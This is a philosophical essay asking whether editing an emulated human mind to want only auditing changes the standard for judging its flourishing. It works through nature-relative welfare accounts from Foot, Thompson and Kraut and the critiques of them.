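# Whether editing a mind changes the standard by which its flourishing is judged

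## The edited worker and the two verdicts

Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. An account of welfare is nature-relative if it makes what is good for a being depend on what sort of being it is. This idea comes from Aristotle, and hardly anyone disputes it in everyday cases. Strong sun is good for a cactus, a cold mountain stream is good for a salmon, and a gardener judges whether a cactus is doing well by what is good for cacti. More recently, Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson have based such accounts on a living thing's life form, and Richard Kraut has based one on the powers a being naturally develops.

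These philosophers wrote mostly about plants, animals and people, whose natures nobody had designed. A human mind running on a computer would be different, because anyone who held its file could change what it wants. Suppose someone edits such a mind to want very little, then gives it everything it wants. One follower of a nature-relative account could conclude that a person has been harmed, while another could conclude that a new kind of creature is flourishing.

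### Whole-brain emulation

An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and act as that person would. To make one, technicians would scan the brain to record its cells and their connections, then build a program that passes signals along the same routes. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes this from a simulation, which reproduces a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation reproduces them through the same internal causes. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it has none. Removing boredom from an emulation therefore changes the mechanism that made the person bored, whereas stopping the diary-trained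 model from writing about boredom changes its prose.

The human case is a long way off. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain yet mapped at the level of single synapses is about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and that people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a researcher who spent a year on the problem guesses that the first human emulation will probably come within a few decades, but not within a few years.

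Employers would have a financial reason to edit emulations. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) tries to predict what a labour market full of emulations would look like. Because emulations are cheap to copy, the supply of workers has almost no limit, and Hanson expects nearly all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. The employer pays for that hardware whether the worker running on it is auditing, daydreaming or talking to a friend. An edit that turned the idle hours into working ones would be worth a good deal, and the employer would need to pay for it only once, because every later copy would carry it.

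Hanson expects such workers to come mostly from selection rather than editing. In the opening chapters of *The Age of Em*, competition leaves a population made up mostly of copies of the thousand humans best suited to the jobs, "workaholics" who already "love their jobs". Editing plays a smaller part because people understand brains too poorly to do more than tweak them. Later in the book, he says emulations are unlikely to lose any big human capacity completely, and more likely to have weaker inclinations towards such things as art, sex or parenting. The case below goes further than his forecast by removing several inclinations entirely. This makes the philosophical question easier to see, but a verdict on the extreme case may not apply to the mild one.

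### The running case

In this invented case, a firm scans the brain of an accountant who sings in a choir, phones her sister on Sundays and finds ledger work hard to bear by the fourth hour. The firm wants an auditor, so it edits the resulting emulation. An edit is a deliberate change to an emulation's capacities, desires or feelings. This one removes boredom, the wish for company and all interest in anything outside auditing, but leaves memory, language and arithmetic unchanged. The edited worker can still give the sister's phone number and recite the words of the last piece the choir sang, but it never wants to do either. It deeply enjoys auditing for as long as the firm runs it.

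The case assumes that the worker has experiences, since on most views it would otherwise have no welfare. It also treats how well the worker's life goes as separate from whether the firm wronged the accountant by deceiving her or profiting from her scan, because a person can be wronged and still do well.

There are three versions. In the *late edit*, the emulation runs unedited for a year, during which it gets bored, befriends other emulations and misses the choir. The firm then edits it. In the *early edit*, the firm alters the scan before running it, so the emulation never wants company, although it remembers wanting it as a human. In the *edited line*, the firm copies an edited mind into a large population, say a hundred thousand workers, who deal mainly with one another and are never bored.

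The worker can be functioning identically in all three versions when someone asks how it is doing. The versions differ in what came before and in who else is around. Many people will feel that the late edit is the worst, perhaps because someone already existed who would have minded it. Others will find the edited line the worst, because it is so much larger. Anyone who gives the three different verdicts has to say which difference is responsible, and it cannot be a difference in what the worker can now do or feel.

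### Two verdicts on the same facts

On one verdict, the edited worker is a human being doing badly. It lacks friends, play and curiosity about anything beyond the ledger, all of which belong to a good human life. The fact that it doesn't miss them does not show that it is doing well, because the edit also removed its ability to miss them. On the other verdict, the worker is a new kind of being doing well. It does what such beings do superbly, enjoys it, and has everything its kind needs.

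The philosophers Groll and Lott, in *Is there a role for 'human nature' in debates about human enhancement?*, give an example of how two such verdicts can arise. A pigeon without wings is missing something, but a hedgehog without wings is not. Even exact measurements of a wingless body would not show whether anything had gone wrong with it unless we knew what kind of animal it was.

The two parties to the dispute over the worker could likewise draw up a list of facts about it and agree on every item. The list could include its error rate, its hours, what it reports feeling, how it answers a colleague who suggests a chat, and how signals now pass through the circuits that used to produce boredom. It could also include the worker's whole history, with the scan and the edit, and what it would do in any situation either party can think up. No further experiment would divide them, because they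 predict the same result. They disagree only when one writes "impaired" or "missing" and the other writes "free of", since each of those words compares the worker with something that is not on the list.

The worker's kind is harder to settle than a bird's, though. The further facts that settle a bird's kind are easy to find and all agree: its parents were pigeons, it hatched from a pigeon's egg, and it has a pigeon's skeleton. The facts about the worker conflict. It has a human being's memories and language, and its design derives from a human brain, but it was never born, has no human body, and wants only one thing, which no human being has ever wanted to the exclusion of all else. Someone can know all of this and still be unsure which facts should count.

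### Good as and good for

A kind is the category in which one places a being to judge its flourishing. It may be a biological species, but need not be. A standard is the description of a good life for a kind, against which one measures its members.

A being is good *as* a member of its kind if it is a good specimen, and something is good *for* a being if it benefits that being. Groll and Lott illustrate the difference with the mayfly, an insect of which only a few in thousands reach adulthood. A particular mayfly might be an excellent one, but it still seems fair to ask whether its life is any good for it. If the answer could be no, then a standard drawn from a being's nature would let us grade specimens but learn nothing about their welfare.

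Groll and Lott think that the gap is only apparent. Sunshine is good for a cactus because it enables the cactus to do what cacti characteristically do, and a stream is good for a salmon for the same reason. They argue that it would be odd for these things to benefit the organism if the life they make possible were not itself good for it. So living well as a member of its kind must be good for an organism in the fullest sense. They apply this to a zoo tiger that gets its meat without hunting. The meat is good for the tiger, and the tiger may well enjoy it, but it is still worse off for not hunting.

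The argument is most persuasive for cacti, which have no point of view from which their lives could seem bad to them. It is less secure for a mind that can judge a life bad or, like the edited worker, delightful. A critic can accept that flourishing is good for whatever flourishes but deny that flourishing consists in living as one's kind does. To defend the verdict that the worker is a human doing badly, a philosopher must therefore show that the worker is worse off, not only that the worker is a poor specimen of humanity.

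The firm, meanwhile, will report that the worker is a very good auditor. It is making a third assessment, based on the requirements of the job, and a person can meet those requirements even when the job is ruining them.

### The parts of the judgement

Anyone who judges the worker's welfare by its nature assigns the worker a kind, derives the standard for that kind, and measures the worker against that standard, whether or not they notice these steps. Let k(x) be the kind of a being x, and S(k) the standard for kind k. The welfare of x is then the fit between x's actual life and S(k(x)).

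An edit that turns x into x′ always changes what is measured, because x′ has different capacities, desires or feelings from x. It is an open question whether k(x′) is still k(x). If it is, the standard is the same and only the worker has changed in relation to it. Otherwise the standard has changed too, and the claims that the worker was doing well before and is doing well now rely on different standards.

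Suppose the human standard had six items: memory, reasoning, skilled work, friendship, play and curiosity about the world. The edited worker has only the first three, and so meets half the standard. Now suppose there were also a kind called the auditing mind, whose standard had only those three items. The same worker meets that standard in full. A real standard would not be a checklist, and its items would depend on one another, but the example shows the difficulty that the verdict can improve without any change in the worker.

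An edit need not be a loss, even if the creature is still judged by the standard of its original kind. Groll and Lott grant that a tiger might be better off if it could run at 150 miles an hour, provided the speed helped it hunt and eat as tigers do. They also imagine a deer whose hide is as supple as other deer's but much harder to pierce, and call it, if anything, an especially good deer. Suppleness is useful to a deer, and being easy to pierce is only a side effect. They contrast this with heartbreak, because the openness that makes people vulnerable to loss also makes love possible.

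This test gives different results for different parts of the accountant's edit. The wish for company looks like the openness in love, because removing it would remove friendship too. Boredom is harder to classify. If it is only a by-product of an active mind, then a human without it might resemble the tougher deer, and the firm has done the worker a small favour. But boredom also seems to have a purpose, since it prompts people to find a better use of their time, and in that case its removal helps explain why the worker never looks up from the ledger. Even someone certain that the worker is human therefore has to judge each part of the edit separately.

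Groll and Lott discuss an alteration that does change the kind when they answer an objection about a tiger that can do philosophy. The objection is that philosophy would enrich the tiger's life, so there must be goods for a tiger that tiger nature does not explain. They reply that a tiger as tigers now are would get nothing out of a philosophy group, and that an animal altered enough to benefit from one would no longer be a tiger but a "phiger". They leave open how much alteration is enough, and they doubt that any general answer is available. The edited worker raises their problem in reverse, because the firm has only taken things away. That seems to favour the verdict of a damaged human, since a pigeon that loses its wings is still a pigeon. But the edit removed most of what the accountant cared about, and it left a mind that is organised, stable and happy around a single activity, which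 is not how injuries usually turn out.

Classifying the worker as a new kind of being doesn't guarantee the verdict that it is doing well, either. The worker still has a human being's command of language and decades of memories, but barely uses them. The standard for its new kind might well include using them, in which case the worker would be doing rather badly. Someone might also hold that the worker is human and that absorbed mastery of a craft is most of what a human life needs, and conclude that it is doing well. The three steps therefore allow more verdicts than the two people usually reach.

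The question does not arise in this form for pure hedonists, who think only pleasure and pain count, or for pure desire theorists, who think only getting what one wants counts. Each group applies one standard to every being that can feel or want, so they can judge how the worker is doing without first settling which kind of being it is.

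## How Foot and Thompson derive a standard from a life form

Foot and Thompson have to ask what kind of living thing something is, because they think nobody can even describe what it is doing without some idea of the answer. Thompson, Foot's student, worked out how we think about living things, and Foot used his account in *Natural Goodness* (2001) to explain what makes people and their actions good. Both begin with ordinary descriptions rather than a list of good things. They ask what we must already know to say, for example, that a bird is nesting or that a cat is missing a leg.

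### Why a description needs a life form

To be alive is to do some of the things that living things do, such as eating, breathing or growing. Groll and Lott, who set out Thompson's argument step by step, call these vital processes. To see something as alive is therefore to see a process in it as a vital process. But the physical facts about a process do not settle which vital process it is. An amoeba reproduces when it divides, but when a cell in someone's thumb divides, she has only maintained her thumb. Thompson points out in *Apprehending Human Form* that the two divisions are so alike that an introductory textbook will describe the essentials of both on the same pages. To tell them apart, we need to know how amoebas live and how human beings live. Thompson calls each of these ways of living a life form.

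What an organism's parts are depends on its life form in the same way. A dragonfly's wings have little in common physically with a sparrow's, and they would still be wings if something ate the dragonfly before it flew. A biologist who dissects a young jellyfish can identify its reproductive organs, even though it never reproduced, because she knows from other jellyfish how this form of life reproduces. Thompson compares a life form to a language. The same sounds can mean different things in different languages, so a listener cannot tell what a speaker said from a perfect recording of the sounds alone.

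Thompson uses an invented case to show how we can discover a life form by watching individuals. This may seem circular if we need to know the life form to describe the individual.

### The umbrella jelly

A jellyfish expert diving on a distant reef finds a tiny specimen with stubby tentacles, many mouths and a thin bell that spreads over the rest of it like an umbrella. She takes it for a cross jelly and suspects that a pollutant has stunted it. She is already thinking in terms of a life form, since she recognises the tentacles as tentacles and considers them too short for a cross jelly, but she is mistaken about the kind. Then she finds that the reef is full of them, and so is another reef many miles south, which no such pollutant could have reached. She decides that she has found a new species and calls it the umbrella jelly.

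In her monograph, the expert reports that the umbrella jelly has 144 tentacles, and that it starts as an egg, turns into a polyp, and then becomes a medusa, the adult form with the bell. Thompson calls such statements natural-historical judgements. They use a timeless present tense, and they explain one another. For instance, how the bell contracts helps explain how the animal moves and reacts to predators.

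None of these statements reports an average. Adults lose tentacles, so the average umbrella jelly probably has fewer than 144. Suppose every adult lays 300 eggs and dies. If the population is stable, about one egg in 300 grows up. If thirty did, the population would be more than 24 million times as large after five generations. The monograph's statement that the egg becomes a polyp and then a medusa is true, although hardly any eggs do so.

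Groll and Lott use the mayfly to separate two meanings of "What happens next?" If we ask it about a particular young mayfly, the answer is probably that it will die. If we are asking how mayflies mature, the answer is the next stage on the way to adulthood, which most mayflies never reach. They also mention the birds around Chernobyl, which have smaller brains than other birds. They think these birds are stunted, and would still be stunted if the radiation had spread worldwide and no bird had a larger brain.

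The size of the edited line therefore does not support the firm's case by itself. A hundred thousand workers who never get bored could all be damaged. The jellyfish expert gave weight to numbers because they helped her rule out a pollutant, but everyone already knows that editing made the workers alike.

### From description to defect

Once we have a natural history, we can evaluate individuals. The cat has four legs, and this animal is a cat with three, so it is missing a leg. Thompson, in *Three Degrees of Natural Goodness*, calls this a natural defect. He thinks the verdict is no more mysterious than the description, because anyone who could describe the animal as a cat already had what they needed to reach the verdict. The inference needs no separate premise about value. The general standard for when any cat is sound or defective in some respect is the natural history rewritten in evaluative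 terms.

This rule is too strict. The blue tit has a blue patch on its head, but a blue tit without one can live unhindered. As Levy (2009) explains, Foot thought that Thompson had not isolated the judgements that support an evaluation. She wanted only those about features that play a part in the life of the species. The male peacock's bright tail attracts mates, so a drab peacock has a natural defect, but as far as Foot could see, the blue tit's patch does nothing. For plants and animals, a feature plays a part if it helps the species maintain itself and reproduce.

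However, Foot does not measure human lives by survival and offspring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018) explains that she sees a "sea change" when we come to human beings. Other animals go for the good things they see, whereas people go for what they see as good, and they can reason about it well or badly. For Foot, practical reason is a human capacity that can work or fail, as eyesight can. She accepts that being unable to have children is a defect in a human being, but denies that this makes choosing not to have them defective. She regards vices as defects of the will. She holds that someone who sees no reason to keep a promise is failing to respond to a reason that human beings have, and that family and friendship give people further reasons.

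What counts as reasoning well also depends on the life form. Thompson argues that we have no more insight into what would be a reason for a Martian than into what would be good eyesight for one. Justice might have no place in a Martian's sound reasoning. He also sees nothing incoherent in a species whose appetites supply all its goals and which uses reason only to work out how to reach them. He and Foot deny only that human beings are like this. On this view, there is no standard for rational beings in general, so the edited worker's ability to reason does not by itself make the whole human standard apply.

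### Lewens's objection

The derivation depends on life forms existing in nature. Tim Lewens, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, argued in 2012 that the Aristotelian idea of a species' nature has no basis in biological fact. He thinks the only respectable notion of human nature is a very permissive one, covering whatever dispositions human beings reliably have. Human nature in this sense has changed often, and the notion gives no guidance about whether to change it again. Because the Aristotelian idea is so tempting, he thinks debates about enhancement would go better if nobody mentioned human nature.

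Groll and Lott reply that the statistical notion depends on the one Lewens wants to drop. They examine the philosopher Allen Buchanan's definition, on which human nature includes traits that most mature human beings have and that education and training cannot easily remove. To apply it, we need to know who is mature and what counts as education. We can't judge maturity by age, because a stunted animal can outlive all its healthy relatives. Nor is everything that affects a child's speech education, since cutting out the child's tongue would affect it too. In both cases we need an idea of how human development goes when nothing interrupts it, and this idea is already non-statistical. They add that Lewens himself says he will not address the most important parts of Foot's and Thompson's work.

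The reply works against anyone who wants to rely on statistics alone. But Lewens also objected that Foot and Thompson show only that people are intuitive Aristotelians, and a way of thinking could be indispensable to us without matching anything in nature. Groll and Lott answer that without life-form judgements, biologists could not identify any living things to study. In *Neo-Aristotelian Naturalism and the Evolutionary Objection*, Moosavi thinks Foot's followers must also show that plants and animals really do have a flourishing of their own, which biologists could not leave out of a full account of them. She argues that biological findings bear on whether they do.

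We can also distinguish a working organ from a defective one without appealing to a life form. Joseph Millum (2006) defends an account on which a trait's function depends on its evolutionary history, and he argues that we should defer to it wherever it conflicts with Foot and Thompson's. His account isn't statistical either. If hearts spread because they pumped blood, then their function is to pump blood, even if most hearts now fail at it. Groll and Lott's point about maturity therefore doesn't refute Millum's account, though it does refute Buchanan's definition.

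William FitzPatrick, whose objection Moosavi discusses, raises another difficulty for Foot. He takes the evolutionary view that the ultimate function of every trait is to spread the organism's genes. A trait could do that well and still make the animal's life worse.

### From good as to good for

Even if biology doesn't undermine the idea of a life form, a natural defect makes an individual a poor specimen, and we still need an argument that it makes the individual worse off. Groll and Lott's argument from the cactus and the salmon was meant to supply one. They add that a benefit can become a harm when the life form changes. A salmon does well at the bottom of a mountain stream, where a baby would drown, and a baby does well in someone's arms, where a salmon would suffocate. They think this pattern would be hard to explain if what is good for an organism had nothing to do with its life form.

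Someone can accept the pattern but explain it differently, at least for creatures that feel. Moosavi notes a possible account on which a sentient animal's welfare depends entirely on its own desires and its capacity for pleasure and pain. Life form would still matter in practice, because it affects what an animal enjoys and what hurts it. But changing what the animal enjoys would change what is good for it.

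Groll and Lott count a zoo tiger as worse off for not hunting, but this example probably doesn't settle which of these explanations is right. They note that even the tiger's meat is good for it only because it suits a tiger's digestion. To show that the lack of hunting is a loss, they appeal to the common belief that it is bad for animals to be well fed but idle. Better zoos give their animals something to do. However, an idle tiger is probably also bored or frustrated, so a hedonist would recommend the same improvements. A tiger that had lost all wish to hunt would be a better test, but ordinary beliefs about zoos do not come from watching tigers like that.

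The tiger that runs at 150 miles an hour raises the opposite problem, because it seems to benefit from something a tiger can lack without being defective. Groll and Lott's condition was that the speed must help it live as tigers do, so speed that disrupted its other vital activities would not benefit it. Some edits could meet this condition. Suppose the firm had only doubled the speed at which the accountant's emulation got through a ledger, so that it finished by noon and spent the afternoon singing with other emulations. No human works that fast, but the change would help the emulation live a human life.

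Lott (2018), in *Foot's Grammar of Goodness*, concludes that a creature's excellence can lead to harm through bad luck but is never itself the harm. He discusses Foot's example of the swiftest deer in a herd, which runs ahead of the others and falls into a hunter's trap. Lott distinguishes between having a sound capacity and exercising it without hindrance. The deer's speed took it to the trap, but the deer is harmed because it can no longer run or feed, and perhaps because it has broken a leg. Both are departures from the life of a deer.

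Bull elk are a harder case, because fighting over females is part of how elk live, and the fights often injure and sometimes kill them. Lott replies that the fighting is not bad for the elk, but the injury is, because it stops him from doing what elk do. He rejects the idea that losing a fight might be as normal for an elk as being sterile is for a worker bee, since the losing elk is able to mate and is trying to. One bull's good life therefore consists partly in preventing another's. Lott accepts that some species may be like this. He is confident that human beings are not, but admits that the connections between "good as", "good for" and life form do not prove it.

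These replies are consistent, but they make the view very hard to test. If harm is only what damages an animal's capacities or impedes its characteristic activities, then no characteristic activity could be harmful in itself, however much it hurt. FitzPatrick had used the similar fights of elephant seals against Foot, and Moosavi answers that flourishing, in the sense Foot needs, does not have to match our intuitions about welfare. That may rescue the theory of function, but it is less helpful for judging the seal's welfare, because we can agree that a battered seal is living exactly as seals do and still wonder whether its life is good for it.

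Foot has better evidence in the human case. She asks whether anyone would have benefited the Wests, a couple who abused and murdered people, by helping them go on enjoying that life. Most people would say no, which suggests that we do not always count getting what one enjoys as a benefit. But the Wests' wickedness may explain this answer, and the edited worker is not wicked. A closer comparison is Lott's example of someone who refuses to cooperate with an evil regime and spends years in solitary confinement, with nothing to read and nobody to talk to. She has acted well, but her life goes badly because she can no longer do much of what makes up a good human life. The worker also lacks company but does not mind. A hedonist will say that the difference in how they feel is what matters. Foot's followers will say that the prisoner's life would be lacking even without her distress, and that the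 worker's life is lacking in the same way.

### Two natural histories of the worker

Foot's evaluations apply only to living things, and a program does not eat or grow. But Thompson writes, "Thought and speech are phenomena of life if anything is," and he holds that nothing can think unless it bears a life form to which thinking belongs. On his view, if the worker thinks, it bears some life form.

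Suppose that it is the human one. The following judgements are plausible parts of our natural history:

- Human beings make friends and miss them.
- They keep up with their relatives.
- They grow tired of doing one thing and turn to another.
- They play and make music.
- They are curious about matters that have nothing to do with their work.
- They treat the distress of someone close to them as a reason to help.

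The worker fails all six. Foot would ask what part each plays in human life, and most clearly play one, since people depend on one another from birth. Failing the last is a failure of practical reason. If the sister fell ill, the worker would understand the news but see no reason to ring her. Foot usually blames people for defects of will, but the firm caused this one, so it resembles an injury more than a vice.

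The worker also has no legs and no stomach, but this cannot count against the edit, because the emulation had neither before the edit. A follower of Foot who judges emulations as human must either treat them all as severely disabled or explain why the body matters less than the rest.

In an essay on euthanasia, Foot listed some basic goods of which a human life needs at least a minimum. The list, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes the support of a family or community, hopes for the future, rest at night and not being driven to work far beyond one's capacity. The worker never works beyond its capacity and doesn't need rest. But it has no community to support it, and it could hope only for another ledger, so it is doing badly in several ways by the human standard.

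Now suppose that someone writes a different monograph:

*The auditing mind begins as a scan of a human brain. As it develops, it loses boredom and the wish for company. The mature auditing mind audits, and takes deep pleasure in auditing. It uses language to read ledgers and to query entries. It reproduces when someone copies its file. It retains memories of a human life, which play no part in how it lives.*

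Judged as an auditing mind, the worker has no defect. Its memories of the choir are like the patch on the blue tit's head, so it can leave them unused without being defective. The edit counts as a stage of growth rather than a mutilation. In the late edit, the unedited year is like a jellyfish's polyp stage, and the edited mind is no more damaged than the medusa that follows. How we describe copying the file also depends on the life form, as it does with cell division. Copying is reproduction for an auditing mind, whereas on the human reading the firm has made a hundred thousand copies of an injured person.

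Even the contrast between the elk and the bee does not settle the question independently. The worker resembles the losing elk because it still has the language and memory that friendship requires, but it also resembles the sterile bee because it is not trying to make friends. Which resemblance matters depends on whether friendship belongs to the worker's form of life.

The second monograph sets a standard for an individual only if it is true of a life form that the individual actually bears. Writing a natural history doesn't make the individual bear the life form it describes. If it did, anyone could write a natural history of "the tripod cat", on which a cat that has lost a leg in an accident is in perfect condition, and nothing would ever have a defect. Thompson does rule out a life form that only one individual could possibly bear, but this excludes very little here, since the firm could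 copy even a single edited worker. What else decides which life form an individual bears is a separate question, and the steps from life form to standard assume it has been answered.

The jellyfish expert was in the same position. While she believed that her first specimen was a cross jelly, she judged it badly deformed, and she would have been right if it had been one. Later she judged the same specimen sound, apart from perhaps a few broken tentacles, because she had learned which species it was, not because she had found a mistake in her reasoning about tentacles.

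Asking the worker would not settle whether it is human or an auditing mind. Thompson thinks we know from the inside, rather than by studying human behaviour, that justice gives human beings reasons to act, and that our seeing it this way is part of what makes us the kind of creature we are. The worker could say with equal confidence that ledgers give it reasons to act and its sister does not. If it is an auditing mind, it may be correctly reporting the reasons auditing minds have. If it is human, the firm's edit has damaged the capacity it is using to answer.

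## How Kraut derives a standard from a being's own powers

Foot and Thompson need to know an individual's life form before they can say how it is doing, but Richard Kraut seems not to. In *What Is Good and Why* (2007), he argues that what is good for a complex organism is the maturation and exercise of its natural powers, a view he calls developmentalism. This suggests that we could judge the edited worker by finding out which powers it started with and how far it has developed and used them, without first classifying it.

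### Growing up

Kraut writes that living things flourish when they grow, mature and make full use of the capacities that "(under favorable conditions) they naturally have at an early stage of their existence". A seedling that can put down roots flourishes by doing so, and a disease that prevents this is bad for it. Human beings have cognitive, emotional, sensory and social powers as well as physical ones. A person flourishes by having these powers, developing them and enjoying their use.

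These headings are broad, and Kraut fills them in largely by thinking about children. LeBar (2008) explains in *Development and Reasons* that Kraut relies on what nearly everyone believes about when a child is growing up well or badly. Few people doubt that a child who never learns to speak has missed something good, even if they disagree about whether an adult should be a banker or a monk.

Kraut also uses children to argue against desire theories. A toddler wants many things that would hurt her and has no considered plans that could correct those wants. Her parents spend years changing what she wants, and they do it for her good, so they must have some idea of her good that does not come from her desires. The firm has also changed what the worker wants, so its report that the worker gets everything it wants is no better evidence of flourishing than the same report about a toddler would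 be. We still have to ask which powers the change developed and which it closed off.

Kraut does give feelings a role. He adopts as a "plausible working hypothesis" the claim that something can be good for a person only if she enjoys it, and Guy Fletcher (2009), in a review of *What Is Good and Why*, calls the resulting view a hybrid. On this view, if the firm sent the worker to a choir, singing would do the worker no good, because it would not enjoy singing. Auditing is good for the worker, because it exercises some of the worker's cognitive powers and gives it great pleasure. The worker therefore has one real good, but could get most of the others only if it were edited again.

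Kraut does not think that liking something more makes it more beneficial, so the worker's enjoyment of auditing matters less than the firm might hope. Sobel (2010), in *The Limits of the Explanatory Power of Developmentalism*, thinks Kraut is mistaken. Someone who enjoys pistachio ice cream but loves chocolate is better off with chocolate, other things being equal, and Kraut cannot explain why, since the person enjoys both. Sobel suggests that Kraut could amend the view so that more enjoyment means more benefit. The worker would then be judged better off, because it enjoys auditing deeply, but it would still lack the social powers the firm removed. Kraut gives cognitive, affective, social and physical powers roughly equal weight, so the firm cannot reply that it removed only the less important ones.

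### Differences from Foot and from perfectionism

Kraut begins with what benefits a being, whereas Foot begins with what makes something a good specimen and then has to show that being one is a benefit. For Kraut, to say that something is good for a fig tree, a poodle or a daughter is to say that it suits them and serves them well. The relation is the same in each case, although the things it relates differ. He therefore doesn't need Groll and Lott's argument from the cactus and the salmon.

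Developmentalism looks like a form of perfectionism, the family of views on which a being's good is to develop and exercise the capacities characteristic of what it is. LeBar reports that Kraut refuses the label, but Theunissen (2023) applies it to him in *Activity, Consciousness and Well-Being*. A perfectionist can start from what is characteristic of human beings and conclude that developing it is good for us. Kraut denies that he is committed in advance to the goodness of whatever nature gives us. He starts instead with things that people already think good for themselves and for other creatures, and notices a pattern in which a living thing has a power that is ready to develop. He counts it in the theory's favour that this one pattern covers the whole living world. The enjoyment requirement also separates his view from strict perfectionism, which could count joyless mastery as good in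 itself.

Kraut also disagrees with the ancient philosophers he studies. LeBar explains that, for them, nature leaves open how a person should develop, so each of us has to work it out, using practical wisdom to direct the growth of our other powers. Kraut instead treats reason as one power among several. Suppose the firm had made the accountant's emulation more sociable and more musical without asking, and the emulation had enjoyed the result. It would be better off by Kraut's standard, but on the ancient view it would still lack something, because it would not have made its good life for itself. Kraut and the ancients would disagree less about the actual edit, which took powers away and left the worker with no reason to think about how to live.

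### The early stage of an emulation

Kraut has good reason to look back to an early stage. If a being's present powers set the standard, a dog that had gone blind would be in perfect condition, like the tripod cat. We avoid this if the standard is what the dog, as a puppy, could have grown up to do.

A dog has one early stage, but an emulation's could be the scanned person's infancy, the moment of the scan, or the program's first run. The verdicts that follow extend Kraut's wording to emulations, which neither he nor the critics discussed here write about. They also assume that an emulation counts as a living thing, since Kraut denies that an artefact such as a car can flourish.

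If the early stage is the accountant's infancy, the standard comes from a baby who could grow up to reason, love, sing and make friends. In both the late edit and the early edit, the worker has lost powers that it had spent decades developing, and a year of running before the edit makes no difference. Both cases therefore receive the same verdict, as does every worker in the edited line. But Kraut's clause refers to an early stage of a thing's own existence, so the worker itself must once have been that baby. The accountant may still be alive, and it is not obvious that the baby became both her and the worker.

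Using the scan as the starting point avoids this difficulty, because the emulation can begin at the scan even though the accountant did not. In both versions, the scan came before the edit and recorded a brain that could be bored and enjoy company, so both workers again fall short. This reading would differ from the last one if the accountant had lost her sense of smell at forty, before the scan. Her emulation would then lack something it should have if judged by her infancy, but would have everything it began with if judged by the scan.

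The scan is also a strange sort of beginning. In the early edit, the worker's file once contained the removed powers if the firm overwrote the original, but never contained them if the firm saved the altered version under a new name. It is hard to believe that how well the worker's life goes depends on how the firm saved the file.

If an emulation begins when it first runs, the late-edited worker is doing badly, because it began with the wish for company and lost it after a year. The early-edited worker is doing well, because it never had the wish and enjoys using the powers it began with. This fits the common feeling that the late edit is the worst of the three. But it has an unwelcome result if the firm copies the late-edited worker a minute after the edit. The copy first runs after the edit, so it is flourishing, while the original, which thinks and feels exactly as the copy does, is impaired.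 The firm could turn an impaired workforce into a flourishing one by deleting every original and running the copies.

### What a mind has naturally

A follower of Kraut could resist that result by asking which powers the early-edited worker *naturally* has. The word cannot exclude everything that somebody made, because technicians made the whole emulation, which would then have no natural powers, and nothing could be good for it. It might mean "from the start, without training", in which case the worker naturally has only the powers the firm left it. Or its natural powers could be those it would have had without tampering.

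One reason to prefer this last meaning is that "naturally" has to rule out powers an editor could add. The firm could edit the worker again to love choirs, or anything at all, so if such potential counted, the standard would have no limit. And if gaining a power through an edit isn't natural, it is hard to see why lacking one because of an edit would be. On this reading, the early-edited worker is doing badly, even if its life began with its first run.

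Dan Turton (2009), in another review of *What Is Good and Why*, objects to the word "naturally" because of what it excludes. He imagines making cybernetic wings for his cat and teaching it to fly. The cat could then catch more birds, which it enjoys, and escape the neighbour's dog, which it dislikes. Flying is not a natural capacity of cats, so Turton concludes that Kraut must deny that flying is good for the cat. Kraut could answer that hunting and escaping are natural capacities, and that the wings help the cat exercise them, much as extra speed helped Groll and Lott's tiger. This answer is less convincing if the cat simply loves flying. Turton's example shows that "naturally" may be too narrow a test for added powers, but this is little help to the firm, because it mostly removed powers, and a theory could count new powers as good without excusing the loss of old ones.

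The words "under favorable conditions" might also count against the early edit. If a toxin reaches a child in the womb and leaves her unable to form attachments, we can still judge her by the powers she would have had in better conditions. The early edit could be like the toxin. The firm will reply that conditions are favourable only relative to a kind of thing, and that a server full of ledgers is favourable to the growth of an auditing mind. In a passage LeBar quotes, Kraut tells us to look for "the process of growth and development that best suits things of its kind". So we must again ask what kind of thing the worker is. We could set that question aside for a puppy, because nobody disputes how its life began or what it would grow into.

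### Which powers count

Even if we knew when the worker began, we would still need to know which of its powers mattered. Human beings can hold grudges and count ceiling tiles, but a good life doesn't have to include either. Sobel argues that Kraut's idea of proper development doesn't really help us choose among our powers. "Developing properly" might mean little more than improving, and a thing's potentialities and capacities might be little more than what it can do or be. Even the desire theory that Kraut opposes would fit this description, since we have the capacity to form preferences and try to satisfy them.

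Sobel thinks Kraut does not first derive a list of human goods from what plants, animals and people have in common, together with an account of the human soul, and then check it against our intuitions about what is good for people. If Kraut instead built the list to fit those intuitions, his theory could not explain or justify them. Sobel recommends reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting theory and intuitions to each other until they agree, but this works only if the theory sometimes gives us reason to revise our intuitions. He finds few places where Kraut's theory does. Kraut argues for the enjoyment requirement before he introduces developmentalism, and he asserts that our powers have equal weight without deriving this from anything about living things.

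In a few places Kraut does try to derive a verdict. He argues that a man whose partner only pretends to love him is not developing his powers, just as imagined exercise does not develop the body. Sobel replies that if Meryl Streep convincingly pretended to love the man, he might end up much better at loving the next person. Kraut may be right that the man needs to be actually loved, but he hasn't shown this by appealing to growth or exercise.

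The gap may not matter much in ordinary cases, because we agree fairly well about what is good for children. It matters more for the edited worker, because our intuitions about that case conflict, and we cannot resolve the conflict with a list built from those intuitions. One person will list friendship, and another will list the power of unbroken attention, which the edit increased. Each can claim that proper development would bring out the power they prefer.

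Kraut had said in the book that the idea of a power waiting to develop organises our thoughts about what is good, and that a more general theory is a stronger one. That explains his aim, but not which powers to include. LeBar's description of the method suggests a better defence. Facts about how children grow up limit the list of powers, because children do not ordinarily grow into people who want nothing but ledgers. This defence works if the worker's standard comes from the accountant's childhood, but if the worker began at its first run, it had no childhood to draw a list from.

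Kraut objects that desire theories count the fulfilment of any desire as good, whatever its content. Fletcher argues that developmentalism faces a similar problem, because people can enjoy using their powers to destroy things. Kraut agrees that there is "no plausibility" in the idea that such activity is good in itself. But he denies that it is a counterexample, because he offers developmentalism only as a generalisation about what is good for us. Fletcher thinks this makes the theory weaker than readers could reasonably have expected.

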